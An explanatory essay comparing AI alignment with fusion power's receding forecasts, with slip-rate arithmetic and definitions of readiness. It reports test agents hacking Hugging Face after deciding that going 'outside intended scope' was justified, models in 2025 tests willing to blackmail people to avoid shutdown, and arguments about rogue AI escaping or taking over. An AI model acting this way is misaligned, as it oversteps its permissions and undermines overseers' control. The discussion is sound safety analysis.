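# Is AI alignment a perpetually receding research goal?

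## Why alignment is compared with fusion power

AI alignment is the effort to get an AI system to pursue what its designers and users intend, including in situations that its training did not cover. People who work on it sometimes hear that their goal, like fusion power, is always some years away. Meanwhile, AI systems are becoming more capable roughly on schedule. If the comparison holds, the date when anyone can show that very powerful AI is safe to build will keep receding, and every plan that depends on reaching it is at risk.

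Controlled fusion means merging light atomic nuclei in a reactor, as the Sun does in its core, and using the energy released to make electricity. The fuel has to reach hundreds of millions of degrees and stay in place long enough to react. Paz-Soldan's *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* ranks achieving this among the great unsolved technical challenges of the age. Fusion became known for missed dates because physicists and governments repeatedly predicted when a power plant would be working, and those dates passed without one.

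Forecasts and targets for fusion power go back to at least the 1950s. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened an international conference in Geneva by predicting that controlled fusion would yield energy within 20 years, according to Scientific American's *50, 100 & 150 Years Ago* (2005). Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* reprinted a heading from February 1968 that read "Power within 30 years." In 1980 President Jimmy Carter signed a law that, according to the review journal Inference, set a national goal of having a demonstration plant at the turn of the century.

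By then people were probably already joking that fusion is thirty years away and always will be. Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?* (2026) looked for the joke's origin without finding it. The earliest printed version in *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be*, a web page on the history of the phrase, comes from a 1990 issue of BusinessWeek, where the physicist Robert Park added that the wait now seemed to be 60 years. In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022), after six decades in the field, described something like a rule in which the wait grows instead of staying the same. When the research programmes were 10 years old, the reactor was 10 years away; when they were 20 years old, it was 20 years away, and so on. Turchi also recalls that people used to make the same joke about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use.

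### Alignment, capability and readiness

Capability is what an AI system can do, regardless of what it is inclined to do. A system can quite easily gain a capability without its alignment extending to it. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gives an example in *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* (2026). Around 2022 he worked at the AI company DeepMind on a model called Sparrow, which mostly answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. The team then trained it to write poetry too, but its good behaviour did not carry over to the new capability. It stayed civil on factual questions but would readily write horrible racist verse.

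In a more serious case, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing proved capable enough to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, called this a misalignment incident. One agent noted that the attack was "outside intended scope", that the task was impossible otherwise and that other agents were doing it, and concluded that they should continue.

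What people "intend" can be unclear, because they may want an AI system to follow the letter of an instruction, the purpose behind it, or their own wider interests, and these can conflict. Großmann points out that people can also reconstruct an intention after the event, so that almost any bad outcome counts as unintended and therefore as misalignment. Specifying the intention before the system acts, and judging its behaviour against that, avoids this problem. Even then, an aligned system can do harm by accident, and a misaligned one may happen to do none.

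So alignment alone does not determine whether to go ahead. Readiness is more useful for that decision. It means having adequate evidence that a system of a given capability is safe to build and use. A company might be ready for a system that drafts letters but nowhere near ready for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Developers could also be unready for a system that is in fact aligned, because they have no way to show that it is.

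Evidence from one level does not simply transfer to the next. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls the present situation alignment "on easy mode". Researchers can still read and understand what their models produce, and they rely on this to make training data, study transcripts and check progress. Once models act in ways that people can no longer follow, many current methods will not work in the same way.

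Alignment and capability can advance at different speeds. A developer can prove a capability with a convincing demonstration, but alignment researchers have to provide evidence that a hazardous behaviour is absent, even when a hostile user or an unfamiliar setting pushes the system towards it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats this as a basic asymmetry between the two kinds of work. It also contrasts mainstream AI research, which improves average performance, with alignment research, which must limit the worst case. A coding model that succeeds at nine tasks in ten is worth paying for, but nobody should run a model that commits sabotage one time in ten.

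Failed experiments also differ in their consequences. Irving observes that when a capability experiment yields a weak model, developers notice and try again, but a sufficiently serious alignment failure may be irreversible. Capability and alignment also differ in how much understanding they require. Many researchers think that more computing power may be largely enough to produce more general capabilities. According to *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), capability can therefore grow while understanding lags, whereas aligning very capable systems requires people to understand them well enough to anticipate flawed objectives.

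Alignment and capability are not wholly separate, though. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on the route from human-level AI to superintelligence, raises the possibility that difficulties with alignment could slow progress in capability, since developers cannot make good use of systems they cannot control.

### The argument behind the joke

Spelled out, the comparison with fusion is an argument with four premises:

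1. No agreed measure shows how far alignment has come.
2. Success is all or nothing.
3. Insiders give dates that prove too early.
4. Capability rises smoothly and predictably.

Therefore readiness will fall ever further behind the systems that developers are building.

Each premise has some support in the field's literature. One premise is that alignment lacks a measure of progress, which would have to show both how much has been done and how much remains. Leike's team measures what has been done with a metric in which one AI system tries to draw misconduct out of another. He calls it "very imperfect" but also the best there is. How much remains depends on how difficult alignment is, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) finds little scientific consensus on that. It quotes Anthropic's view that the difficulty could lie anywhere from very easy to impossible. Fusion researchers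 can at least track a physical ratio, energy out over energy in.

The comparison assumes that both problems are all-or-nothing. A fusion reactor that produces slightly less power than it consumes has no electricity to sell, however much its builders have learned. Similarly, a superintelligence with nearly the right goals might be as deadly as one with entirely wrong goals, and leave nobody to try again. For most of the 2010s, many people working with AI saw alignment as a problem they might have to solve on the first try or face extinction, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026). Some have since become less worried because models have improved in small steps that leave room for correction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which helped found the field, still holds that if anyone builds superintelligence soon with anything like current methods, the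 most likely outcome is human extinction.

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Leike and company co-founder Ilya Sutskever, to solve alignment for superintelligent systems within four years. AXRP's podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the plan, which was to build a trustworthy AI system that does alignment research at about human level, then use it to solve the rest. The four years end in mid-2027, so the deadline has not yet passed. In January 2026 Leike, by then at Anthropic, still described the alignment of superhuman models as an unsolved problem.

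The claim about capability is based on trend lines. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a short overview by an alignment researcher, describes exponential improvement so far, most visibly in METR's graph of the length of tasks AI models can complete. OpenAI went further in a 2026 essay, saying it expected that the recent speed of progress could continue into a stage where AI systems increasingly drive their own development.

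An example with invented numbers shows how these premises lead to the conclusion. Suppose that in 2026 researchers expect to be ready for superintelligence in ten years, in 2036, while developers expect to build it in six, in 2032. The gap is four years. In 2030, developers are on schedule and still expect to build it in 2032. But readiness, like fusion in the joke, is still ten years away, so researchers now expect it in 2040. The gap has doubled to eight years, even though nobody's work has gone backwards.

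The fusion joke has no counterpart to the steady rise in AI capability, which widens the shortfall in alignment the longer the research takes. Missed dates alone would leave alignment in the same position as fusion, with a long and expensive wait during which nothing dangerous gets built. If alignment is also all-or-nothing, as the premise holds, partial success would not remove even part of the danger. And without a measure of progress, researchers have trouble telling whether they are one year from the end or thirty, so a wrong forecast can survive until its date passes.

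The conclusion is about readiness, so it can be true even while alignment improves every year. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* describes roughly this situation. It reports that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not matched the higher stakes that come with greater capability. MIRI says more bluntly that technical progress on safety, alignment and control "has failed to keep up". *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on whether states should compete to build human-level AI first, notes that many commentators think alignment research is advancing substantially more slowly than capabilities.

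### What turns on the answer

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released a one-sentence statement on superintelligence (*Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). Its signatories, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done ..." and strong public support. The scientific condition is close to what readiness means here, applied to the highest level of capability.

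Such a prohibition is temporary if readiness is merely slow to arrive, because work done in the meantime brings closer the point at which it lifts. But if readiness keeps receding, the prohibition is in effect permanent, whatever the people who signed the statement intended.

That ambiguity immediately caused disagreement. Dean Ball, a critic of the statement, wrote that he would have kept quiet if it had simply said that nobody should ever build superintelligence. He objected to the "until proven safe" clause because he did not understand how existing research could proceed under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who had signed the statement, was surprised because he imagined that the drafters had meant the clause as a concession to people like Ball. The exchange appears in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025).

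MIRI asks for a globally enforced moratorium "for as long as necessary". A reader commenting on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* argued that if people cannot speed up alignment work, they have to slow down capability work. Whether a slowdown helps depends on how readiness changes in the meantime. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* complains that advocates of slowing down cannot explain how it would lead to more care and better decisions. Großmann argues that alignment is an ongoing task that changes with its surroundings and cannot be solved once and for all. On this view, a halt that lasts until alignment is solved would never end.

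Developers who keep building are also counting on readiness. Leike wants a model that is as good as humans at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than having people align superintelligence directly. He thinks such a model is in sight. *From AGI to ASI* assumes a sufficient solution to alignment, even after human-level AI, to keep its scope manageable. If readiness recedes, these plans fail too, and more dangerously than a pause would, because AI capabilities keep rising in the meantime.

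## How to tell a receding goal from a slow one

Forecasters keep moving the date back for both slow and receding goals, so the two can look alike for years. They differ in how fast the date moves.

Write H(t) for the years remaining, the time from the moment t of a forecast to the date it predicts. The predicted date is then D(t) = t + H(t), so a forecast of ten years made in 2026 gives 2036. The slip rate s is the number of years by which the predicted date moves back for each calendar year that passes:

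s = dD/dt = 1 + dH/dt

When work goes to plan, the years remaining (H) fall by one each year, so dH/dt is −1 and the slip rate (s) is 0. If a forecaster says "ten years" every year, dH/dt is 0 and s is 1. Two dated forecasts are enough for a rough estimate of s. If someone predicts 2036 in 2026 and 2039 in 2032, the forecast has slipped three years in six, so s is 0.5.

As long as the slip rate s stays constant and below 1, the forecast wait shrinks by 1 − s years each year. A goal that forecasters first put H₀ years away therefore arrives after H₀/(1 − s) years. A four-year goal, like the one OpenAI set for aligning superintelligence, takes 8 years at a slip rate of 0.5 and 16 years at 0.75. If the slip rate stays at 1, the goal never arrives, and if it stays above 1, the forecast wait also grows each year.

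The formula is very sensitive to slip rates near 1. A goal first forecast to take four years takes 16 at a slip rate of 0.75 and 40 at 0.9, but a handful of forecasts is rarely enough to tell those two rates apart.

### The record of fusion forecasts

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested whether fusion is always the same number of years away, as the joke says. They searched the literature for phrases such as "years away" and collected 45 statements, published between 1985 and 2022, that estimated how many years remained. Some estimates were for a demonstration plant, the first to send fusion power to the grid, and others were for the first commercial plant. They fitted a straight line to each group.

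The years remaining fell by 0.252 per calendar year for the demonstration plant and by 0.432 for the commercial plant, so the slip rates are about 0.75 and 0.57. (These slopes come from the paper's table of results. One sentence in its text swaps them.) On these figures, fusion is slow but not receding, and Takeda and colleagues conclude that the popular phrase is technically wrong.

The straight lines are too weak to support that. Their p-values are 0.21 and 0.17, so if the wait had stayed constant, chance alone would produce slopes at least this steep about one time in five and one time in six. Each line accounts for less than 8% of the variation in the forecasts. Extended forward, they reach zero in about 2105 for the demonstration plant and about 2100 for the commercial one, even though the demonstration plant is supposed to come first.

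Curved lines fit much better. A curve with extra terms always fits at least as well as a straight line, but these also have p-values of 0.017 and 0.004, so chance is an unlikely explanation. On the curves, the expected wait for a demonstration plant rose to a peak of 29.2 years in 2006 and then fell, while the wait for a commercial plant peaked at 53.0 years in 2001. Takeda and colleagues close with four figures at ten-year intervals, which match the curve for the demonstration plant. Converting them into dates and slip rates gives this:

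| Year of forecast | Years remaining | Predicted date | Slip rate over the previous decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 | |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 | 1.9 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 | 0.95 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 | 0 |

Fusion's slip rate fell from nearly 2 to 0 over thirty years, so a single average describes neither the first decade nor the last. Anyone extrapolating would have concluded from the first decade that fusion was getting further away, and from the last that it was exactly on schedule.

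A more basic flaw in the data is that Takeda and colleagues counted quotations of the joke as forecasts, because they assumed that people who quote an old estimate share the sentiment behind it. Eleven of the 26 values for the commercial plant are versions of the joke. They entered one in the regression as a forecast of 50 years, although it comes from a book that set out to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away. The number in the joke also fell over time, from 50 in all the versions from 1996 to 2011, to 40 in those from 2014 and 2015, and to 30 in those from 2018 to 2020. This change accounts for part of the apparent progress towards commercial fusion.

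The group making predictions also changed. Several of the entries for 2021 and 2022 report that private companies hope and expect to have reactors running in the 2030s. Adding these companies' predictions can lower the average wait even if none of the earlier forecasters has changed a date.

An institution's statements about its own programme are better evidence. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000) reviews four decades of US congressional committee reports. In 1967 a committee believed that scientists could demonstrate the feasibility of fusion within 10 or 11 years. In 1971 officials gave 1980 as a possible date, a slip of two or three years in four. The expected date for a demonstration reactor slipped faster. Officials first expected one in the mid-1990s, then in 1974 they said the late 1990s, and in 1976 they told Congress that it could not be ready before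 2005 to 2010.

By 1984 the Department of Energy was describing practical fusion power as 40 to 50 years off, and in 1989 Congress remarked that the date kept moving further away. In the early 1990s the department adopted 2025 as its target for commercial fusion, but it dropped that target in 1995 and had none in 2000. These later statements concern commercial power rather than a demonstration reactor, so the whole series should not be read as a single trend, but its first twenty years do not look like those of a programme on schedule.

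### Why a receding date need not mean bias

An honest and well-informed forecaster can produce a slip rate of 1. Such a record therefore doesn't by itself show that the forecasters were fooling themselves or their funders, though they may have been.

Suppose that a goal has a 5% chance of being reached in any given year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. The average wait is 1/0.05, or 20 years. A forecaster who knows this will say "about 20 years" every year until the goal is reached, because a year without success doesn't change the odds. The goal is still reachable. The chance of success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, within ten years and 64% within twenty. But about one in five such goals will still be open after thirty years, and by then the forecaster will have said "20 years" thirty times.

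Her forecasts are unbiased. Each year there is a 95% chance that the predicted date becomes one year later and a 5% chance that success comes 19 years earlier than predicted, so the changes cancel on average (0.95 × 1 = 0.05 × 19). But someone who looks only at goals that are still open sees only the delays. People once made the same joke about electric rocket propulsion as about fusion, but they no longer cite it as a receding goal, because it has been achieved.

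This also limits what the formula H₀/(1 − s) can show. It assumes that a forecast is a timetable, so a slip rate of 1 means the goal is never reached. If the forecast is instead the average of a wide range of possible dates, the goal could still be reached next year despite a slip rate of 1.

Some research does seem to behave like this. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal used the dates when conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia were posed and settled to estimate the share still open after a given number of years. That share closely follows an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. This corresponds to a chance of being settled of about 0.6% a year, roughly the same for a conjecture that has been open for a century as for a new one. Bergal warns of several biases in the sample. For instance, people may remember an old conjecture mainly because someone solved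 it, or a difficult one because it was difficult. The comparison is also most relevant to the parts of AI research that resemble open problems in mathematics, and much alignment work is closer to engineering.

A constant yearly chance of success can justify repeating the same forecast, but not indefinitely. At 5% a year, the probability of seventy years without success is under 3%. A forecaster who had been predicting fusion in "20 years" since the 1950s should have concluded long ago that the yearly chance was lower than she thought.

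John Holdren, a physicist who began working on fusion almost six decades ago and later advised President Obama on science, describes a "long cycle of overoptimism about fusion followed by disappointment" in the Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024, updated January 2026). He would bet against a successful commercial reactor before 2050, mostly because of specific engineering problems, such as the damage that neutrons do to a reactor's structure. This is a stronger argument than pointing to missed dates alone, which could result from either bias or bad luck.

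Forecasts with probabilities attached could distinguish a receding goal from a slow one. When a group of forecasters gives goals a 40% chance of being reached within ten years, about 40% of those forecasts should come true. A forecast of "twenty years away" can't be checked this way.

### When elapsed time is the only evidence

The forecaster with the 5% goal knows her yearly chance. Usually nobody does, and in the worst case people know only how long they have been trying. J. Richard Gott, a Princeton astrophysicist, proposed a rule for this case in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Someone who comes upon a thing at a random moment in its life is as likely to be in the first half of that life as in the second, so there is an even chance that it will last at least as long again as it already has. More generally, the probability that the remaining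 time is at least Y times the elapsed time is 1/(1 + Y).

For an unsolved problem, the rule sets the median time remaining equal to the time already spent. Each year without success therefore adds a year to the median wait, so dH/dt is 1 and the slip rate is 2. The US government has funded fusion research for 75 years, since 1951, so the median date of success would be 2101. After another year without success, it would be 2103. Gott's 95% range for the time remaining, from 1/39 of the elapsed time to 39 times as much, runs from about two years to about 2,900.

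Turchi's rule for fusion has the same form. He calls fusion a "self-similar" problem, in which "the only time scale is the elapsed time". Under his rule, the forecast years remaining would have risen by one every year. The published forecasts do not fit this pattern over the whole period. In Takeda and colleagues' figures, only the decade from 1992 to 2002 comes close.

Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, defends his rule with tests. In one, he applied the 95% range to the 313 heads of state and government who were in power on the day his original paper came out, and it held for 94.55% of them. But the top of that range is about 1,500 times the bottom, so it is easy to land in, and passing this test does not make the median useful for any particular case. Gott also lists occasions when he would not use the rule, such as a wedding, where the guests have come to see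 the marriage begin and so have not arrived at a random moment in it. The same problem applies to a research programme in the week of its launch.

*Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) raises a more serious objection. The argument about random moments works for an observer who knows that something is under way but not how old it is. Once the observer learns its age, the forecast depends on their earlier beliefs about how long such things last, with durations shorter than that age ruled out. Gott's rule follows only if, under those earlier beliefs, the chance of lasting beyond a given time is inversely proportional to that time. Caves therefore reserves the rule for phenomena with "no identifiable time scales".

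In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won baseball's World Series since 1917, and Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. But baseball has a time scale, because about thirty teams compete for one championship each year. Caves calculates that if every team had an equal chance each year, the White Sox would have had a 26% chance. They won in 2005. One victory proves little, but an analyst who knew how the competition worked had no reason to use the length of the drought.

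Another drawback of applying the elapsed-time rule to alignment is that someone has to choose a starting year. Counting from 2010 gives a median of 16 more years, and counting from 2000 gives 26. A slip rate of 2 is best understood as the rate to expect when the work itself provides no information. Turchi suggests that a field can get that information from fast, repeated experiments. Engineers working on electric propulsion could build, test and rebuild quickly and often, so they could measure their pace without relying on the age of the programme. Useful fusion experiments may be too big and expensive to repeat in this way.

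### Three causes of slippage

Dates slip for different reasons, and these call for different remedies. The work may be harder than expected. The money, people or equipment the forecast assumed may never arrive. The goal itself may also change.

The joke brings to mind one cause in particular, which is difficulty discovered late. In the mid-1970s, American fusion experiments typically heated electrons to between a tenth and a fifth of the temperature a reactor would need. Theory predicted that heat would escape from the fuel in a significantly different way just above that range. Any date for a power plant therefore depended on conditions nobody had yet explored, much as a date for aligning superintelligence depends on future models that people won't be able to read and check as they do today's.

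Some difficulties appeared later still. ITER, an international project to build a very large experimental reactor, was near the end of its design phase in the 1990s when new technical doubts arose, partly because American theorists now understood such machines better. According to Rowberg, those doubts helped delay the decision to build it, and uncertainty about that decision was a leading reason Congress pulled out of the project. Here the date moved back because knowledge had improved. When better knowledge causes the delay, the list of known problems grows as the work goes on.

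Missing inputs are easier to overlook, because people remember the date in a forecast and forget the condition attached to it. ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) is the best example. ERDA, the US agency then in charge of fusion research, did not commit itself to one date. Others would decide the budget, so its planners laid out five paths, each with its own level of funding:

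| Path | What the planners assumed | Demonstration reactor running | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research continues at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | |
| II | Funds grow, but their availability limits progress | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III | Funds are ample but reasonably limited | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Many problems are tackled at once, with money a secondary limit | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
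| V | Every reasonable request is met immediately | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Paths II and IV cost almost the same in total, with the faster programme slightly cheaper, but they differ in how much Congress has to provide in any one year. The planners also considered how the physics results might affect the date. On path III, favourable results from the leading reactor design would bring it forward to 1995, and disappointing ones would put it back to 2005. Only the choice of budget could make the date as early as 1990 or mean that it never came.

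Officials told Congress in 1976 to expect a reactor no earlier than 2005 because, according to Rowberg, the government had chosen to go more slowly than path III. The delay did not require a failed experiment. Congress then set a target of 2000 in the 1980 law but never appropriated the money to meet it. The yearly appropriations that Rowberg lists for 1978 to 1998 add up, after correcting for inflation, to about 29% of the cost of path III. For 1995, the planners had wanted just over $1 billion in 1978 dollars, and the programme got about $170 million. At the average rate for the whole period, the programme would not have spent the full cost of path III until about 2050.

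If progress is proportional to funding, and a programme gets a fraction f of the funding its schedule assumes, then the years remaining fall by f each year and the slip rate is 1 − f. With 29% of the assumed funding, the slip rate is 0.71. It could be higher, since some experiments are useless until someone can afford the whole machine, and ERDA warned that path I might never produce a reactor.

The funding that the 1998 forecast assumed never came, so the forecast did not fail in the ordinary sense. It is also no evidence that the money would have worked. The doubts about ITER suggest that at least some of the difficulty was real and would have emerged on any budget, perhaps earlier on a larger one. A delay caused by missing inputs can be recognised because the funded work goes roughly as planned while the overall schedule slips. An alignment forecast that assumes a certain number of researchers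 or amount of computing power needs the same check before anyone counts it as a miss.

Fusion's goal has moved little. A demonstration plant that would have satisfied the planners of 1976 would still count today. The commercial goal is less stable because, as Holdren notes in his Belfer Center paper, a fusion plant has to compete with whatever other clean power sources are available when it is ready. Alignment is much more exposed to moving targets. The target is fixed if the goal is to be ready for a system of a stated capability, but it changes each year if the goal is to be ready for the most capable system anyone is currently building. In the second case, researchers could finish everything on their original list on time and still be as far from ready as when they started.

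## What it would mean to be ready

Anyone who predicts when alignment will be solved has to say what would count as solving it. Researchers use "solving alignment" to mean at least five different goals, and a date that is realistic for one can be far too early for another. The premise that success is all or nothing also fits some of these goals much better than others.

### Five goals with one name

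The most ambitious goal is a method that would align any superintelligence, however powerful. In the 2023 podcast interview *Jan Leike on OpenAI's massive push to make superintelligence safe*, Leike, then co-leading OpenAI's Superalignment team, said he didn't know how to achieve this and doubted that anyone did. He thought the problem might be beyond any human now alive.

He considered it "substantially easier" to align the next model, and companies already attempt this with every release. In tests early in 2025, several companies' models were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic addressed this by adding some training data, and in its tests the problem has been close to zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, as Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved*. But success with one model doesn't guarantee success with the next or at other companies,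 and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face ten months after that release.

A third goal is an automated alignment researcher that people can trust, the human-level system that Leike's plan depends on. In the 2023 interview, Leike said his team's job was to make such a system trustworthy, and he expected that someone would make it capable anyway. Suppose the system writes a paper recommending a new training technique. Reviewers may miss some of the flaws, and human scientists have sometimes got away with fake research for decades. A misaligned system could exploit weak review to promote techniques that give later systems power over people. Researchers would therefore need grounds for relying on work they can't fully check.

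A safety case covers much less. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. If a model only proves theorems on an isolated computer, and a separate program checks each proof, the argument can rest mostly on the isolation and the checking. The developer would need a new argument before giving the same model access to the company's network.

The last goal is scientific agreement, which the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement makes a condition for lifting a prohibition on superintelligence. Experts have to agree that superintelligence "will" be developed safely. This is a stricter condition than agreeing that it "can" be, because researchers might agree that a safe method exists and still doubt that every developer would use it.

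What researchers knew in early 2026 puts these goals at very different distances:

| Goal | What it requires | How near it looked in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A method for any superintelligence | Alignment holds at every level of capability | Remote, with no known method |
| Aligning the next model | The new model behaves as intended, mostly where people can still check | Near, though developers have to repeat it with each release |
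| A trustworthy automated researcher | Expert-level research that people can rely on without checking all of it | In sight, according to Leike, but nobody had established the trust |
| A safety case for one system in one use | Adequate evidence for that use alone | Near for narrow, closely confined uses and remote for powerful, unsupervised ones |
| Broad scientific agreement on superintelligence | Most experts accept both the method and the developers' conduct | Remote, with experts divided even on how hard the problem is |

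No one can score a forecast without a stated goal. If a company promises to solve alignment by 2030 and has a trustworthy automated researcher by then, it can claim success, while a critic who expected a general method judges that it failed.

Researchers already draw opposite conclusions from much the same evidence. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* he argues, without being fully certain, that getting AI systems to do what people intend "is basically happening". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment work, agrees that most current models are pretty well aligned. But in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he says he is still very worried because he thinks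 researchers have not yet met the hard parts. The two disagree about what future systems will be like, but Hubinger could accept nearly everything Garriga-Alonso says about today's models and still say alignment is unsolved.

### Solving, handling and avoiding the problem

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives more exact definitions in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), starting from two aims he calls Safety and Benefits.

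Safety means avoiding a loss of control. He defines an AI system as having "gone rogue" if it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown or escaping from its computer. Humans lose control if rogue systems become the dominant actors on the planet, with people sidelined or dead. An AI general that obeys a dictator's order to invade a neighbouring country has not gone rogue, however terrible the result, but one that refuses to give the army back has.

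The benefits condition requires only access to most of the good that superintelligent AI could do. A society that could use AI to cure cancer but chooses not to still meets it.

Humanity fails on alignment if it fails on Safety. Carlsmith then distinguishes three ways of not failing:

- **Avoiding** the problem means not building superintelligent agents at all, which is the present situation.
- **Handling** it means building them and keeping control, but without becoming able to get most of their useful work safely. People might be able to use them only for mathematics, say, or only under extreme restrictions.
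- **Solving** it means building them, achieving both Safety and Benefits, and being able to get their main useful work safely, at the standard they would reach if they were trying their best to do it as people want.

Carlsmith calls Safety without Benefits "costly non-failure" and would accept it if necessary. So even for superintelligence, there are outcomes between complete success and catastrophe. A developer who can only handle the problem keeps control, and may still get the main benefits by other means, such as using less powerful AI for the work that superintelligent agents can't safely do.

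His definition of solving is deliberately weak, and he lists five stricter standards that it leaves out:

- "Safety at all scales" requires being able to go on safely to the most powerful AI that anyone could ever build.
- "Fully competitive safety" adds that this must be possible at the pace of even an extremely reckless rival.
- "Permanent safety" rules out a loss of control for ever.
- "Near-term safety" rules it out for roughly the first few decades after superintelligence arrives.
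- "Complete alignment" requires AI systems that fully share the values people would hold after reflecting without limit.

Carlsmith leaves most of these for later because people who had solved the problem in his sense would have safe, superintelligent help with the rest. With that help, they might learn that nobody can safely go any further.

A company could meet his definition and still be too late to prevent a disaster, for instance because a less careful rival's system had already escaped. Solving alignment in this sense therefore falls well short of the condition in the October 2025 statement, which covers anyone who develops superintelligence.

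One version of the all-or-nothing premise rests on the standard of complete alignment. It holds that an AI system with nearly the right goals is as deadly as one with entirely wrong goals. This follows only if neither outside restrictions nor inner rules such as "don't lie" can hold a superintelligence back, it will not let anyone correct it, and small errors in its values, pursued to the extreme, leave the future worthless. Carlsmith does not assume any of these conditions. If people can still correct a system, its goals need only be good enough that it accepts correction and helps to keep its successors correctable.

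This weakens the idea that getting alignment nearly right is worthless. But a system that won't accept correction could still do irreparable harm the first time it has the chance.

### The argument that there is only one attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humanity will get a single attempt at aligning superintelligence. They call "navigating the gap between before and after" the central difficulty, in a sentence quoted by *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. The argument has four premises:

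1. Before a certain point, AI systems cannot take over the world even if they try, so people survive their mistakes and can correct them.
2. After that point, they can. If they are misaligned and do take over, nobody is in a position to try again.
3. When developers reach that point, all their direct evidence comes from weaker systems.
4. The stronger systems differ from the weaker ones in ways that affect alignment. For one thing, they have a real opportunity to take over.

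Alignment therefore has to work the first time, under conditions that nobody has been able to test.

The fourth premise may look weakest, since engineers often extrapolate successfully from tests. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) defends it with the example of Mars Observer, a NASA space probe launched in 1992. NASA lost contact with it after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked through a valve, collected in the feed lines for eleven months and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers had experience from earlier probes and knew the relevant physics very well. They could have tested the probe in a vacuum chamber, but no chamber on Earth would have reproduced eleven months of weightlessness.

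The science behind AI alignment is much less mature than the science behind Mars Observer, which makes the example more worrying. But Mars Observer is only one probe, and Yudkowsky chose it because it failed. Other spacecraft have worked on the first attempt, sometimes in conditions that engineers could only partly reproduce.

Another possible objection is that the argument needs a sudden jump in capability. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* criticises the book for implicitly assuming a sharp threshold, with AI either too weak to help much with alignment research or already too dangerous to use. But *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book, says its scenario deliberately features AI systems that cannot improve themselves much until well after humans have lost power. A commenter on the non-review describes the gap as one between failures that people can observe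 and learn from and failures that kill the observer. Developers might cross that gap in small steps, but what they learned before crossing it would still have to hold afterwards.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with the fall of France. From 1929 the French built the Maginot Line, a costly chain of forts, but left gaps where they thought the terrain would slow an invader. They calculated that a German army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the forests of the Ardennes. In May 1940 the Germans got through faster than that. Their battalions crossed the border one after another, so the invasion was gradual in a sense, and France could have lost many small engagements without losing the war. But it had no time to rebuild its defences between battalions.

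A commenter on *Irretrievability* points out that Germany, in the same example, also had only one attempt, and its plan worked. Having a single attempt makes any failure permanent, but the chance of failure depends mostly on how much of what developers learn from weaker systems still holds for stronger ones.

### How far trial and error can go

Garriga-Alonso thinks developers can fail at alignment many times "and still be OK", because a new model is too expensive to build, and improves too slowly during training, to give anyone a sudden decisive advantage over the rest of the world. Progress has also been very smooth. If so, no single model takes people from being safe to being helpless, and the second premise doesn't apply to any one release. Leike also expects that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models.

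Some of the dispute has been a misunderstanding. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often blurs the claim that alignment has to succeed on the first critical try with the claim that nobody can learn anything from earlier tries. Other researchers added that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, or that developers may catch them attempting a takeover, and that people would learn something from either. Defenders of Yudkowsky answered in the comments on *Irretrievability* that he had never denied that people could learn from such events, and that the question was whether they would learn enough. Several commenters on both sides accepted that this is a matter of degree.

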